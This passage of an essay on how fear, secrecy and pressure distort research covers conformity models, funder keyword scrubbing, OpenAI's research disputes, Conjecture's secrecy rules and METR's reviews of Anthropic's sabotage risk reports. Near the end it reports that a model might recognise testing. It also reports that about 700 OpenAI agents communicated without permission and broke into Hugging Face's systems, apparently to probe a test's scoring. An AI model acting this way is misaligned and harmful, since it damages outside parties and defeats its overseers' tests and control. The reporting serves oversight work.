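The outcome also depended on who could put pressure on whom. With k at 0.1, researchers in a ring settled on the better method 87 per cent of the time. Where the two methods met in the ring, a researcher had one neighbour using each, so the pressures cancelled out and the researcher chose based on the evidence. Adding one person connected to everybody reduced the figure to 57 per cent, because that person had the most influence and was also under the most pressure. In these simulations, researchers exchange data with the same people they want to please. A real project might be able to separate data sharing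 from social pressure by circulating results widely while giving few colleagues any power over a researcher's career.

Weatherall and O'Connor illustrate the problem with the case of Charles Maitland, a physician who supervised a smallpox inoculation in Turkey in the early 1700s. He knew the procedure worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians.

Nobody has measured k in a real field, and the researchers say that many of their detailed results depend on the settings. They are confident only that conformity generally does harm. It did less harm when one method was clearly better, because the gain from switching then outweighed the awkwardness. It also did less harm when researchers sometimes ignored their colleagues and tried the method they privately preferred, which suggests paying somebody to test the unpopular option. Conformity can even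 help if people share opinions but no data, because copying the majority is then a crude way to pool what they know.

Psychological experiments suggest that safety researchers may be prone to conformity, because their work is both important and hard. In a 1951 experiment, people went along with an obviously wrong group judgement about 30 per cent of the time. Later work found that when experimenters called the task important and paid for correct answers, people conformed less on easy tasks but more on hard ones, presumably because those who were unsure relied on their peers.

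### The case for keeping quiet

A researcher who understands all this may still decide that speaking out would achieve nothing. In *The Kolmogorov option*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) defends that choice through the example of Andrey Kolmogorov, a great twentieth-century mathematician who worked through Stalin's purges without publicly criticising them. According to Aaronson, Kolmogorov knew better than to pick fights he could not win. He founded schools for gifted children, quietly protected Jewish researchers, and kept Soviet mathematics honest by making sure it never threatened the state.

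Aaronson recommends doing honest work on subjects the authorities do not care about, not attacking beliefs they consider essential, and helping them against a shared enemy. He would wait to challenge the orthodoxy until it is weak enough for many people to do so together. He thinks lone dissenters achieve little because nearly everyone already knows, on some level, what they are saying, and because officials who equate dissent with sin will treat a well-argued case as more dangerous than a bad one.

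Aaronson admits that the policy had a dark side. In 1936 Kolmogorov testified against his former mentor, by many accounts because the police had threatened to reveal his relationship with another man. But he did speak out in 1940, when he published a paper supporting Mendel's laws of heredity, which Trofim Lysenko, the regime's favoured biologist, rejected. According to a commenter on a later essay, Soviet researchers had repeated Mendel's experiments and claimed to refute him, and Kolmogorov proved that their figures confirmed Mendel's laws.

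The defence of staying silent is strongest when a delay does little harm. Aaronson cites the mathematician David Hilbert, who thought Galileo was right to recant because nobody can deny scientific facts forever. One reader replied that believing for a little longer that the sun goes round the earth would kill nobody, but that Lysenko's theories killed many people. Even a small chance of preventing those deaths might have justified the risk of speaking. Another reader objected to the advice about being useful, since North Korean scientists who reason this way have given their government nuclear missiles.

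Kuran's thresholds also create a problem if all ten researchers in the invented laboratory adopt the Kolmogorov option, because each will wait for a moment that can come only if one of them speaks out first. Aaronson expects changes beyond anyone's control to weaken the orthodoxy, and sometimes they do, but a commenter wondered whether a few martyrs might have to come first.

#### Thunder before lightning

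The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017) that even a trivial falsehood is hard to contain. He imagines that every government and university insists that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on this, but nobody can admit that it is a pretence, so curious and honest people keep trying to correct it and the authorities keep punishing them. Teachers who train students to question things lose their jobs, while those who reward repetition get promoted.

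The falsehood also damages related beliefs. To defend it, physicists must say that light travels more slowly in storms, which contradicts the rest of physics. Old books that describe lightning correctly become hard to explain. If people who accept global warming are also more likely to be right about lightning, their opponents can use their belief about lightning to discredit their belief about global warming.

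Alexander concludes that the Kolmogorov option does no harm only if everyone knows that the orthodoxy is false, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. He still accepts it, since a poor remedy is better than none, but he thinks savvy people should also maintain a "whisper network" to tell newcomers privately what not to say and that their doubts may be right. Such a network can leak, and its members risk blackmail, so it will tend to include only people who already trust each other.

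One commenter complained that the parable is too simple, because anyone can check the thunder rule by watching a storm and the rule serves no purpose, whereas real orthodoxies are harder to check and usually do serve one. Kolmogorov's schools and students also flourished, which counts against the gloomiest prediction, that institutions which reliably produce honest thinkers will not survive.

The argument about connected beliefs is the more useful part for a safety project. Kolmogorov could stay silent about collective farms because no theorem depended on them. But a project that is afraid to say its parent company is moving too fast cannot openly discuss how much time is left, even though the answer affects which research it should do, whom it should hire and what it should test first. Silence about the company's politics or its founder's character would probably do less damage to the research.

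#### Admitting to the filter

Davis is more concerned with a general tilt in what people mention than with one forbidden fact. In his model, nine facts are equally relevant to a decision. Three suit the local majority, three suit its opponents and three are neutral. People start to punish anyone who reports fewer than three welcome facts for every unwelcome one. He scores the discussion by how evenly it covers the nine facts.

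| What people report | Score |
|---|---|
| All nine facts equally | 3.17 |
| Unwelcome facts a third as often as the others | 3.03 |
| No unwelcome facts | 2.58 |

Cautious people therefore recover about three quarters of what complete suppression would lose, because each can safely mention one unwelcome fact and they don't all choose the same one. Davis warns readers to be sceptical of his invented assumptions. The score also treats all facts as equally important, so it would barely change if the group lost the single fact that a safety method fails.

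He complains more sharply about groups that urge everyone to speak the truth while their leading members quietly leave things out. Newcomers who believe the slogan are misled by the group's stated views, and then face hostility when they report what they see. A safety project that advertises its openness may mislead its readers in the same way.

Davis suggests telling readers how you choose what to report, so that they can allow for the selection. This works well for a researcher who can safely say "I publish only favourable results". But as the lightning parable illustrates, admitting to a filter can be as dangerous as stating the fact it hides. Excluding a whole subject is safer. For example, a project could announce that it publishes nothing about its sponsor's products, good or bad. Readers learn nothing about those products, but they can take everything else at face value, as with the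 reporter who always mentions the same three coin flips. The project has to adopt the rule before it sees any results, or the choice of subject becomes another filter.

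## Pressure from states, employers and funders

When a government bans a theory openly, outsiders can at least see what its scientists are forbidden to say. The Soviet Union openly banned genetics, which Lysenko rejected (see section 7). In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison three years later. In August 1948 the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences endorsed Lysenko's views, and institutes then dismissed geneticists and closed their laboratories. The government publicly defended the ban as a victory over a false, foreign science. Genetics recovered only after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

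Pressure is usually less direct than this, and people who give in to it have reasons to hide that they did. Most of the evidence therefore comes from confidential surveys. Since 2025, researchers have also compared what scientists wrote before and after the pressure began.

### A list of grants in Congress

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research. Four of them paid for studies of sexual behaviour, and Toomey argued that research on devastating diseases deserved the money more. The proposal failed by two votes. In October a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised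 and asked the NIH to ignore it, but the NIH reviewed every grant anyway, defended them all and cancelled none.

For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists about what they had done next and sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. Although none of them had lost any money, 51 per cent said that they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One now described the sex workers in their research as "women at risk". About a quarter changed more than the wording, with 7 per cent reframing their studies to make them less sensitive and 17 per cent dropping studies or choosing not to renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them left the country.

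Some of the pressure came from NIH staff who were trying to help. The scientists said that staff often recommended removing the words, and that following a few of the recommendations would have meant doing a different project.

While 71 per cent of respondents agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, only 34 per cent thought it had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner's explanation is that they felt safe because they had already censored themselves. If a manager asks researchers whether they expect to be punished, some may therefore say no because they have learned what to leave out.

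Half of the scientists did not reply, and Kempner did not compare them with scientists who had not been attacked. All researchers adapt their proposals to what funders want, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The controversy also made some scientists more determined. Ten per cent were proud to be on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even those who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves.

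### Scholars who need access to China

A foreign government can refuse a professor a visa, close an archive or question the people the professor interviewed, even though it cannot dismiss a professor who works in another country. For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), Greitens and Truex surveyed social scientists and historians outside mainland China who study the country, and received 562 complete replies to 1,967 invitations in 2018.

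Serious punishment was rare. About 5 per cent had had trouble getting a visa in the previous ten years, and 2 per cent believed China had blacklisted them. About 9 per cent had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for an interview with the authorities. Of those who used archives, 26 per cent had been refused access to material. Officials seldom admitted to a political reason. Archivists usually said they were digitising or reorganising the material, although junior staff sometimes told researchers privately that it was available, but not to foreigners. Consulates often avoided a formal refusal by never issuing the visa.

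Far more people had changed their behaviour. While in China, 49 per cent had described a project differently. Another 24 per cent had moved a project's focus to something less sensitive, and 16 per cent had decided not to pursue one. Two thirds thought their research was sensitive, but about the same share had never received a direct indication that it was. Warnings went to a Chinese colleague (12 per cent) more often than to the researcher (9 per cent). Cautious people stayed well within the limits because nobody knew exactly where they were.

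Many said they kept quiet to protect colleagues and interviewees who could not leave the country. This does not fit neatly into either category from section 1, because the researchers feared that other people would be punished and also withheld information because it could do real harm. An AI researcher who conceals the name of a source inside a company is in a similar position. The remedy is to remove whatever identifies the person, which doesn't necessarily require dropping the finding.

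The pressure's effect on scholars' conclusions is harder to determine. Most accepted careful wording during fieldwork, but all rejected altering a finding. Some thought that secrecy attracted researchers to sensitive subjects and made the literature more critical of the Chinese government. One replied that nobody can count the papers scholars never submitted. Only 20 per cent rated political pressure from China as very important for their research, compared with 41 per cent for tenure and promotion demands and 35 per cent for funding.

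These answers date from 2018. Ito, Lim and colleagues write in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026) that conditions for research on China have since tightened considerably.

### American research since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and against what he called gender ideology. Federal agencies began screening research grants, and newspapers published lists of words the agencies were reportedly looking for, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". The lists were unofficial, and researchers did not automatically lose a grant for using a listed word. But by January 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds most fields outside medicine, had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

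Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports on a survey that asked scientists what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. The next table compares their answers with those from the two earlier surveys. The surveys asked different questions, so only large differences in the answers mean much.

| | Changed wording | Changed a study's focus | Dropped a study or a plan for one |
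|---|---|---|---|
| US scientists whose grants came under attack in 2003 | 51% | 7% | 17% |
| Scholars of China outside the mainland, 2018 | 49% | 24% | 16% |
| US scientists since January 2025 | Over half | Almost half | Over a third |

In the recent survey, 43 per cent had also warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public.

By late 2025, 21 states had passed laws limiting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Ithaka S+R surveyed 4,003 academics for *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, and 20 per cent said they had avoided research topics because of state laws or policies. The figure was 29 per cent in states with these limits, even though the laws mainly concern teaching. Education and nursing researchers were more likely than social scientists to have avoided topics, and mathematicians were less likely.

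The response rate was only 2.98 per cent, however. People with a grievance have more reason to answer such a survey, and people who are afraid have less. If nobody who ignored the invitation had avoided a topic, the true share would be about 0.6 per cent:

0.20 × 0.0298 = about 0.006

That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the people who did not reply. Differences between groups are somewhat more reliable, because the people who did not reply were probably similar in every state.

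Other surveys suggest what researchers fear. Rowsell reports that 64 per cent of political scientists who censored themselves were worried about harassment, 48 per cent about losing jobs or promotions and 26 per cent about legal penalties. In answers to open questions in another survey, 48 per cent of ecological scientists mentioned being silenced, according to The Wildlife Society. Many of these researchers would still be afraid if a law protected only their jobs.

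#### What economists wrote

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, avoided the problems of surveys by studying 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually post a working paper before any journal has reviewed it, so its date is close to the time of writing. The study divided the American papers by whether the writers' universities got a larger or smaller share of their research money from the federal government than the median university. If economists were responding to the government, papers from the more dependent universities should have changed more.

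The share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. The two groups had not been diverging before 2025. A comparison with British economists gave similar results. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, so the change went beyond word choice.

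The fall also occurred among papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, and the government does not directly control working papers. Rohner and colleagues therefore think that self-censorship explains the fall better than cancelled grants do. But when they classified each economist by his or her own university instead of by the whole team's, the fall was only about half as large and might have been due to chance.

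The fall of one paper in forty is much smaller than the half of scientists in surveys who had changed their wording, but the two figures measure different things. Most economics papers have nothing to do with these subjects, and people have more reason to change a grant application than a working paper. The first figure also comes from comparing two groups of universities, so it leaves out any change that affected both equally.

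#### When the funder edits the record

The NIH went further than the rumoured lists. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that guidance of 4 March 2025 told NIH staff to request a new version, with "the DEI language removed", of grants that contained such language but did not support DEI activities. A federal court struck down the directives that June. The NIH later described renegotiated titles and abstracts as terms of the award.

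Xie and colleagues compared the public summaries of continuing projects in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 5,461 summaries contained at least one word from a list the NIH later used for screening. In 2025, 39.7 per cent of them no longer contained any. The year before, fewer than one in a thousand had lost all such words.

The edits also removed projects from the categories the NIH uses to report its spending to Congress and the public. Software assigns projects to these categories based on their text. In the category for research on racial and ethnic minorities, 99.4 per cent of projects with unchanged summaries stayed, compared with only 15.7 per cent of projects whose summaries no longer named such a group, although the NIH was still paying for them. Reviewers who did not know which projects had left the category judged that 42 of the 50 removed projects they examined had met its definition the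 year before.

The edited summaries don't show whether scientists changed their research or only how they described it, although the official totals make it look as if they abandoned much of it. The summaries also don't show who made each change, so an edit that an official demanded looks the same as one that a nervous scientist volunteered. Kempner's scientists had a similar worry, because deleting keywords made their work harder to find in the NIH's database.

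Climate researchers have the same problem. GovExec (2026) describes how someone studying the effect of weather on soybean disease might write only about the disease and the conditions in which it occurs. The findings could stay the same, but someone searching for climate research might never see them.

Changing a project's wording protects it only if the authorities object to the wording. Xie and colleagues found that the NIH was 37.8 percentage points more likely to end grants naming sexual and gender minorities than other grants, after adjusting for the number of listed words, the field and the type of grant. A laboratory whose sponsor dislikes the phrase "catastrophic risk" could call its work "reliability research" and continue. If the sponsor objects to the research itself, a new name will at best delay the dispute, and it will make the research harder for others to find.

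### OpenAI and its researchers

An employer can apply pressure in more ways than a distant government can, because it assigns work, reviews drafts and writes the contracts. The best-known complaints in AI are about OpenAI.

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised board member Helen Toner for co-writing CSET's report on costly signals (see section 4), which implicitly criticised the company and praised Anthropic for delaying a release. Nobody stopped Toner from publishing the report. The dispute became public only after the board had dismissed Altman and he had returned.

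OpenAI also restricted what employees could say after they left. From at least 2019 it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders learned of this in 2024 because one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told a journalist. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said that it had never taken back anyone's shares. The threat may still have kept people quiet, as it did with Kempner's scientists. For about five years, outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not tell how many had signed such an agreement.

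Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports his complaint that the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Brundage wrote, fairly mildly, that so many people examined whatever OpenAI released that it was hard for him to publish on every topic he cared about. He also thought that outsiders dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from a company. OpenAI replied that independent work would give him a wider impact, and offered him money, computing power and early access to its models. Altman had commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell post, which suggests that the parting was friendly, that Brundage was careful, or both.

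#### The dispute over economic research

The most specific accusation concerns research on jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economics team had left as a result. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the head of global affairs, a specialist in political damage control.

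OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it had to take responsibility for outcomes as well as study them. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore summarises the message as a call to "build solutions" and not just publish.

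A company can reasonably want its researchers to propose solutions to the problems they report. But if a study predicting job losses has to wait for a remedy, while a study of time saved needs none and can appear at once, readers will see mostly favourable results even if nobody intends to hide the others.

The press accounts do not identify any particular study that OpenAI withheld, and the company has since published unwelcome results. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* reports that OpenAI's economists put 18 per cent of American jobs at high near-term risk from AI. OpenAI's own account covers more than 900 occupations and discusses whether entry-level jobs will still let people learn a profession. The company also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work.

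So OpenAI does not suppress all bad news about jobs. The published analysis cannot show whether the company withheld worse news in 2025 or would have published this analysis without the criticism. The people who left did not gain by speaking, which makes their testimony more credible, but WIRED's sources were mostly anonymous, and employees who disagree about a paper's quality may also call its rejection censorship. The economics team probably felt pressure to produce favourable work, but how much this changed what the public learned is unknown.

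#### The wider industry

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid studying the harm their products do once people are using them, and that they increasingly keep findings internal. They examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of AI from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as persuasion, misinformation and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

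However, the figure for universities was only 6 per cent, and no company reviews most of what academics write, so fear of embarrassing an employer cannot explain why both groups neglect these subjects. A shortage of data may explain more of the neglect, since companies control the records of how people use their systems. Strauss and colleagues found that academics who get access usually need the company's approval to publish. A company also does not need to suppress a paper if it can decline to share the data.

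### Colleagues and journals

Scientists also put pressure on each other, often with good intentions. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. Clark, Jussim and colleagues argue that the censors are often scientists who want to protect themselves, a colleague's career or a vulnerable group.

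In a national survey they cite, 34 per cent of US faculty had felt pressure from peers to avoid controversial research, and 25 per cent were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The survey also found that 91 per cent were at least somewhat likely to hold back in publications, meetings or presentations, or on social media, though that must include a lot of ordinary tact.

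In a survey of 468 American psychology professors, most were reluctant to speak openly about some of their empirical beliefs, particularly conclusions that reflect badly on historically disadvantaged groups. Professors who thought a taboo conclusion was true censored themselves more than those who thought it false. Such conclusions therefore seem less widely believed in professional discussion than they are, which is the filtering described in section 7. These conclusions may be false, but colleagues cannot correct a mistaken belief that nobody will admit to holding. Only a minority of the professors wanted to punish people who reported taboo conclusions, so some of the fear may come from overestimating how many colleagues would object.

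Journals have begun to state such motives openly. *Nature Communications* published and then retracted a paper reporting that young female scientists had more influential careers if more of their senior collaborators were men. It then promised to pay more attention to potential harm. *Nature Human Behaviour* announced that it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Editors say these policies protect people whom research can hurt. Clark and colleagues reply that the harms are mostly vague and that hardly anyone has checked whether they occur. They accept that caution may be reasonable if research increases the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic.

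The account by Clark and co-authors needs some caution too. Part of their evidence comes from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation where some of the co-authors work. They also admit that an author whose bad paper a journal rejected may honestly believe the journal censored it.

### Telling fear from secrecy and caution

Commercial secrecy, caution about hazards and fear can all leave the same gap in the literature. An organisation can also misstate its reason for not publishing, and "we cannot discuss this for safety reasons" sounds better than admitting to commercial secrecy or fear. But what it leaves out often indicates the real reason.

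| Reason | What goes missing | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Methods and data that a rival could use | Would the company show the result to someone who is not a competitor? |
| Caution about hazards | Ideas or instructions that people could misuse | Who could do harm with this, and how? |
| Fear | Conclusions that would anger someone powerful | Would the same study have appeared if the result had been the opposite? |

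A forecast of job losses gives rivals little technical help and doesn't help criminals. If OpenAI did withhold such forecasts, the most likely reason is that they would have alarmed customers, investors or politicians. But a company would keep a new training method secret whether or not it made anyone look bad. A report that a model helps people design weapons may be both dangerous and embarrassing, and a company could sincerely cite the danger while withholding the report because of the embarrassment.

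Experimenters can answer the last question in the table. Clark and colleagues describe a study by Ceci and others in which ethics boards judged research proposals that were identical except for the group they concerned. The boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than proposals to test for discrimination against women or minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them to the other proposals, a difference that could not be seen from a single rejection.

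Clark and colleagues suggest sending journals papers with the same methods and opposite results, and making reviews of rejected papers public. An AI company could run a simpler version of the first test. Before a study begins, the people who approve publication could read the design and write down what they would do with each possible result. A reviewer who would publish good news about jobs but ask for more work on bad news would have to say so then.

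### What might protect researchers

#### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report crimes, fraud or serious danger to the public. They would suit someone like Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who alleged in 2024 that the company broke copyright law in training its models, which OpenAI disputes. They don't suit Cunningham's complaint well, because a company does not usually break the law by declining to publish an economist's forecast. Protecting disclosures about dangers as well as crimes would help a safety researcher whose employer hides a failed test, but not one who has only reached an unpopular conclusion.

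The law could go further by voiding agreements, like OpenAI's, that stop people from criticising a company after they leave. Nobody would then have to risk a large sum to reveal such terms, as Kokotajlo did. The ban could cover only promises not to criticise, so legitimate trade secrets could stay protected.

#### A right to publish

Publication rights deal more directly with an employer's veto. A contract could give the company a fixed time to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, after which the researcher could publish regardless of the paper's conclusion. Academics who work with AI companies need this most, because companies often insist on approving their papers. An outside referee, rather than the company, could settle disputes about what is dangerous, since the company might use danger as an excuse to block a paper.

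The surveys suggest that a right to publish may not be enough. Tenure is about the strongest protection a researcher can have, yet Kempner found no clear difference between scientists with and without it, though her sample was small. Clark and colleagues point out that tenure does not prevent ostracism or the loss of resources. Even a researcher with a perfect contract still needs the company's data for the next study, and may avoid using a right that would end the relationship. Researchers also need someone to defend them. In the Ithaka S+R survey, academics trusted their department head to defend their freedom much more than they trusted the university's president or board, so a right that only the board can enforce may reassure few of them.

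#### More than one funder

Having several funders should reduce fear, because no single funder can then end a project. Rohner and colleagues' comparison gives this some support, since economists at universities less dependent on federal money changed their research topics less. But those universities may also differ in other ways.

It is hard for researchers to diversify their funding when one funder is much larger than the others. A quarter of Kempner's scientists said the controversy had made them more likely to look for money outside the NIH, but all except eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. They said only the federal government could pay for studies on the scale they wanted. AI safety has a similar problem, as MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy showed (see section 5). There is no sign that Open Philanthropy used this dependence to influence what MIRI published,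 but a researcher may be wary of criticising such a large donor even if the donor makes no threat.

Several funders with the same views also give little protection, just as friendly critics are a poor check on errors. A project can depend on things besides money, too. One scholar whom Greitens and Truex surveyed advised students to design research that would survive the closing of any single archive. A safety project could do the same by testing models from several companies, including some that anyone can download. When Brundage left OpenAI, he had not decided whether to accept the help it offered. He thought that accepting might compromise his independence, or at least make it look compromised.

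## Disclosure short of full publication

A safety project that is worried about publishing a result can still share it with some people. Each of the main ways to do this reduces a hazard but sacrifices some feedback or trust.

| Arrangement | Feedback and trust it keeps | Hazard that remains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reviewers | Informed criticism, but little for the public to judge | A reviewer may leak the result | The project picks its friends |
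| Outside evaluator with confidential access | Close checking, and a verdict that the public can read | The evaluator's staff or computers may leak | The evaluator softens its criticism to keep its access |
| Redacted report | Public criticism of whatever is left | Readers may work out the missing parts | The project removes what embarrasses it |
| Delayed release | Full criticism, but late | The same as for publication, unless defences improve in the meantime | The date keeps moving |
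| Private research network | Repeated discussion among specialists | Grows with every new member | Members share the same assumptions |

### One company's rules for secrets

In July 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a set of rules for its staff. The policy covered only information that would speed up the development of AGI, such as code that trains AI systems faster. It expressly excluded information that would merely hurt the company's reputation. This guards against the common abuse of labeling embarrassing information as hazardous, although Conjecture itself decided which information was which.

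The rules classed each project as secret, private or public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private project only with certain groups, which might include another safety organisation, and a public project with anyone. A coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, knew about every secret and private project. Anybody could ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse.

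Making a private project public was much harder, because all its members had to agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. This rule defends well against the unilateralist's curse, but it gives every member a veto (see section 6). The outsiders Conjecture was considering were Yudkowsky and three other well-known alignment researchers, all of whom had commented on the policy. They were well qualified to judge a hazard, but less likely to notice a mistake shared by their whole field.

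Conjecture restricted secrets even inside the company because each extra person is another possible leak. If 30 people each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, and their chances are independent, the probability that all of them do is:

0.95³⁰ = about 0.21, or 21 per cent

If thirty people know a secret and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that it stays secret is 74 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, that chance falls to 4 per cent. If three people know and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that it stays secret is 86 per cent. Sharing research with a few reviewers is therefore far safer than sharing it with a whole company.

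Conjecture's staff could admit to working on a secret project, but could say nothing else about it. A critic had suggested the same rule for MIRI, where researchers could not even ask about such projects. If outsiders asked Conjecture's staff directly, the staff were to say that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why, so outsiders would at least know that what they heard was filtered.

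Conjecture's rules were clearer about who should decide than about how to decide. They listed five examples of likely hazards and left most other cases to the project leader and the coordinator. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after a months-long trial. It published the policy at the start of that trial, so the document is evidence of what the company intended but not of how well the rules worked.

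### Networks and delays

A private research network extends this kind of trust to people in other organisations. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that independent researchers sign confidentiality agreements in return for access to several laboratories' unpublished work. They could then criticise results they would otherwise never see. But academics need publications for their careers, so few might join. If the members admit only people who think as they do, their agreement with a result will also be weaker evidence for it (see section 3).

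Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, recommended that AI laboratories store sensitive findings in private repositories with a time stamp. Researchers could later use the time stamp to prove who had found something first, which would have answered one of the French objections to Szilard's scheme in 1939. They also recommended a review board to consider catastrophic risks before a laboratory publishes. Its members would come from the safety and security teams, so the board would add expertise but not, by itself, bring in an outsider.

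Delaying publication preserves its benefits if the result is still useful when it appears. Delay reduces the hazard only if something changes in the meantime, for example if a software company repairs a flaw. If a result would help anyone build a more powerful AI system, there may be nothing to repair, and a year's delay postpones the harm by at most a year. That can still be worthwhile if safety researchers use the year well. A project should say what it is waiting for, so that outsiders can check whether it has happened. If the project announces only a date, it can keep moving the date.

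### What METR's reviews changed

The best-documented outside reviews of AI companies come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

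METR (2025) read drafts with and without the redactions, received further private evidence, both written and verbal, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers of the public version could not have checked this, so the review directly addressed the suspicion that a company redacts whatever embarrasses it. The report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had revealed new information and that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices.

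METR was more critical of Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that the model might recognise when someone was testing it, which would make good results less reassuring. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

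METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about this model, but nobody can have such evidence before a release. The review also came too late to influence the decision to release the model.

Anthropic then revised the report. METR reviewed the new version too, published both reviews, and recommended that readers use the first, which judged the original report. This is good practice, because if a company can fix a report before the reviewer publishes anything, readers see only the reviewer's agreement with the final version and never learn what the reviewer found wrong.

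In May 2026 METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on AI that automates research and development. It expected Anthropic to change the public text accordingly. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private evidence METR had from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

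In all these reviews, METR mainly checked an argument that Anthropic had written. This works well for finding a weak step in the argument, but less well for finding a danger that nobody at Anthropic had considered. An evaluator looking for such dangers would have to build its own case from the beginning.

#### Weak terms and leaks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the companies kept more control. A company could leave without any announcement before it approved the use of its private information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR thought this was better than earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

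A company's right to leave silently is the bigger problem, because readers can't tell a company that withdrew over bad findings from one that never took part, just as they can't tell a hidden test result from a test that nobody ran (see section 4). METR could reduce this by naming the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

Evaluators can leak information as well. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that works with several laboratories may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it a more attractive target than a single academic reviewer.

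### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the access they had.

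The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. When their drafts raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. In all, they spent six days there, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. During the later visits they also corrected some of their own mistakes. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name.

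The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents had been responsible. OpenAI had reported, according to The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, but the investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked.

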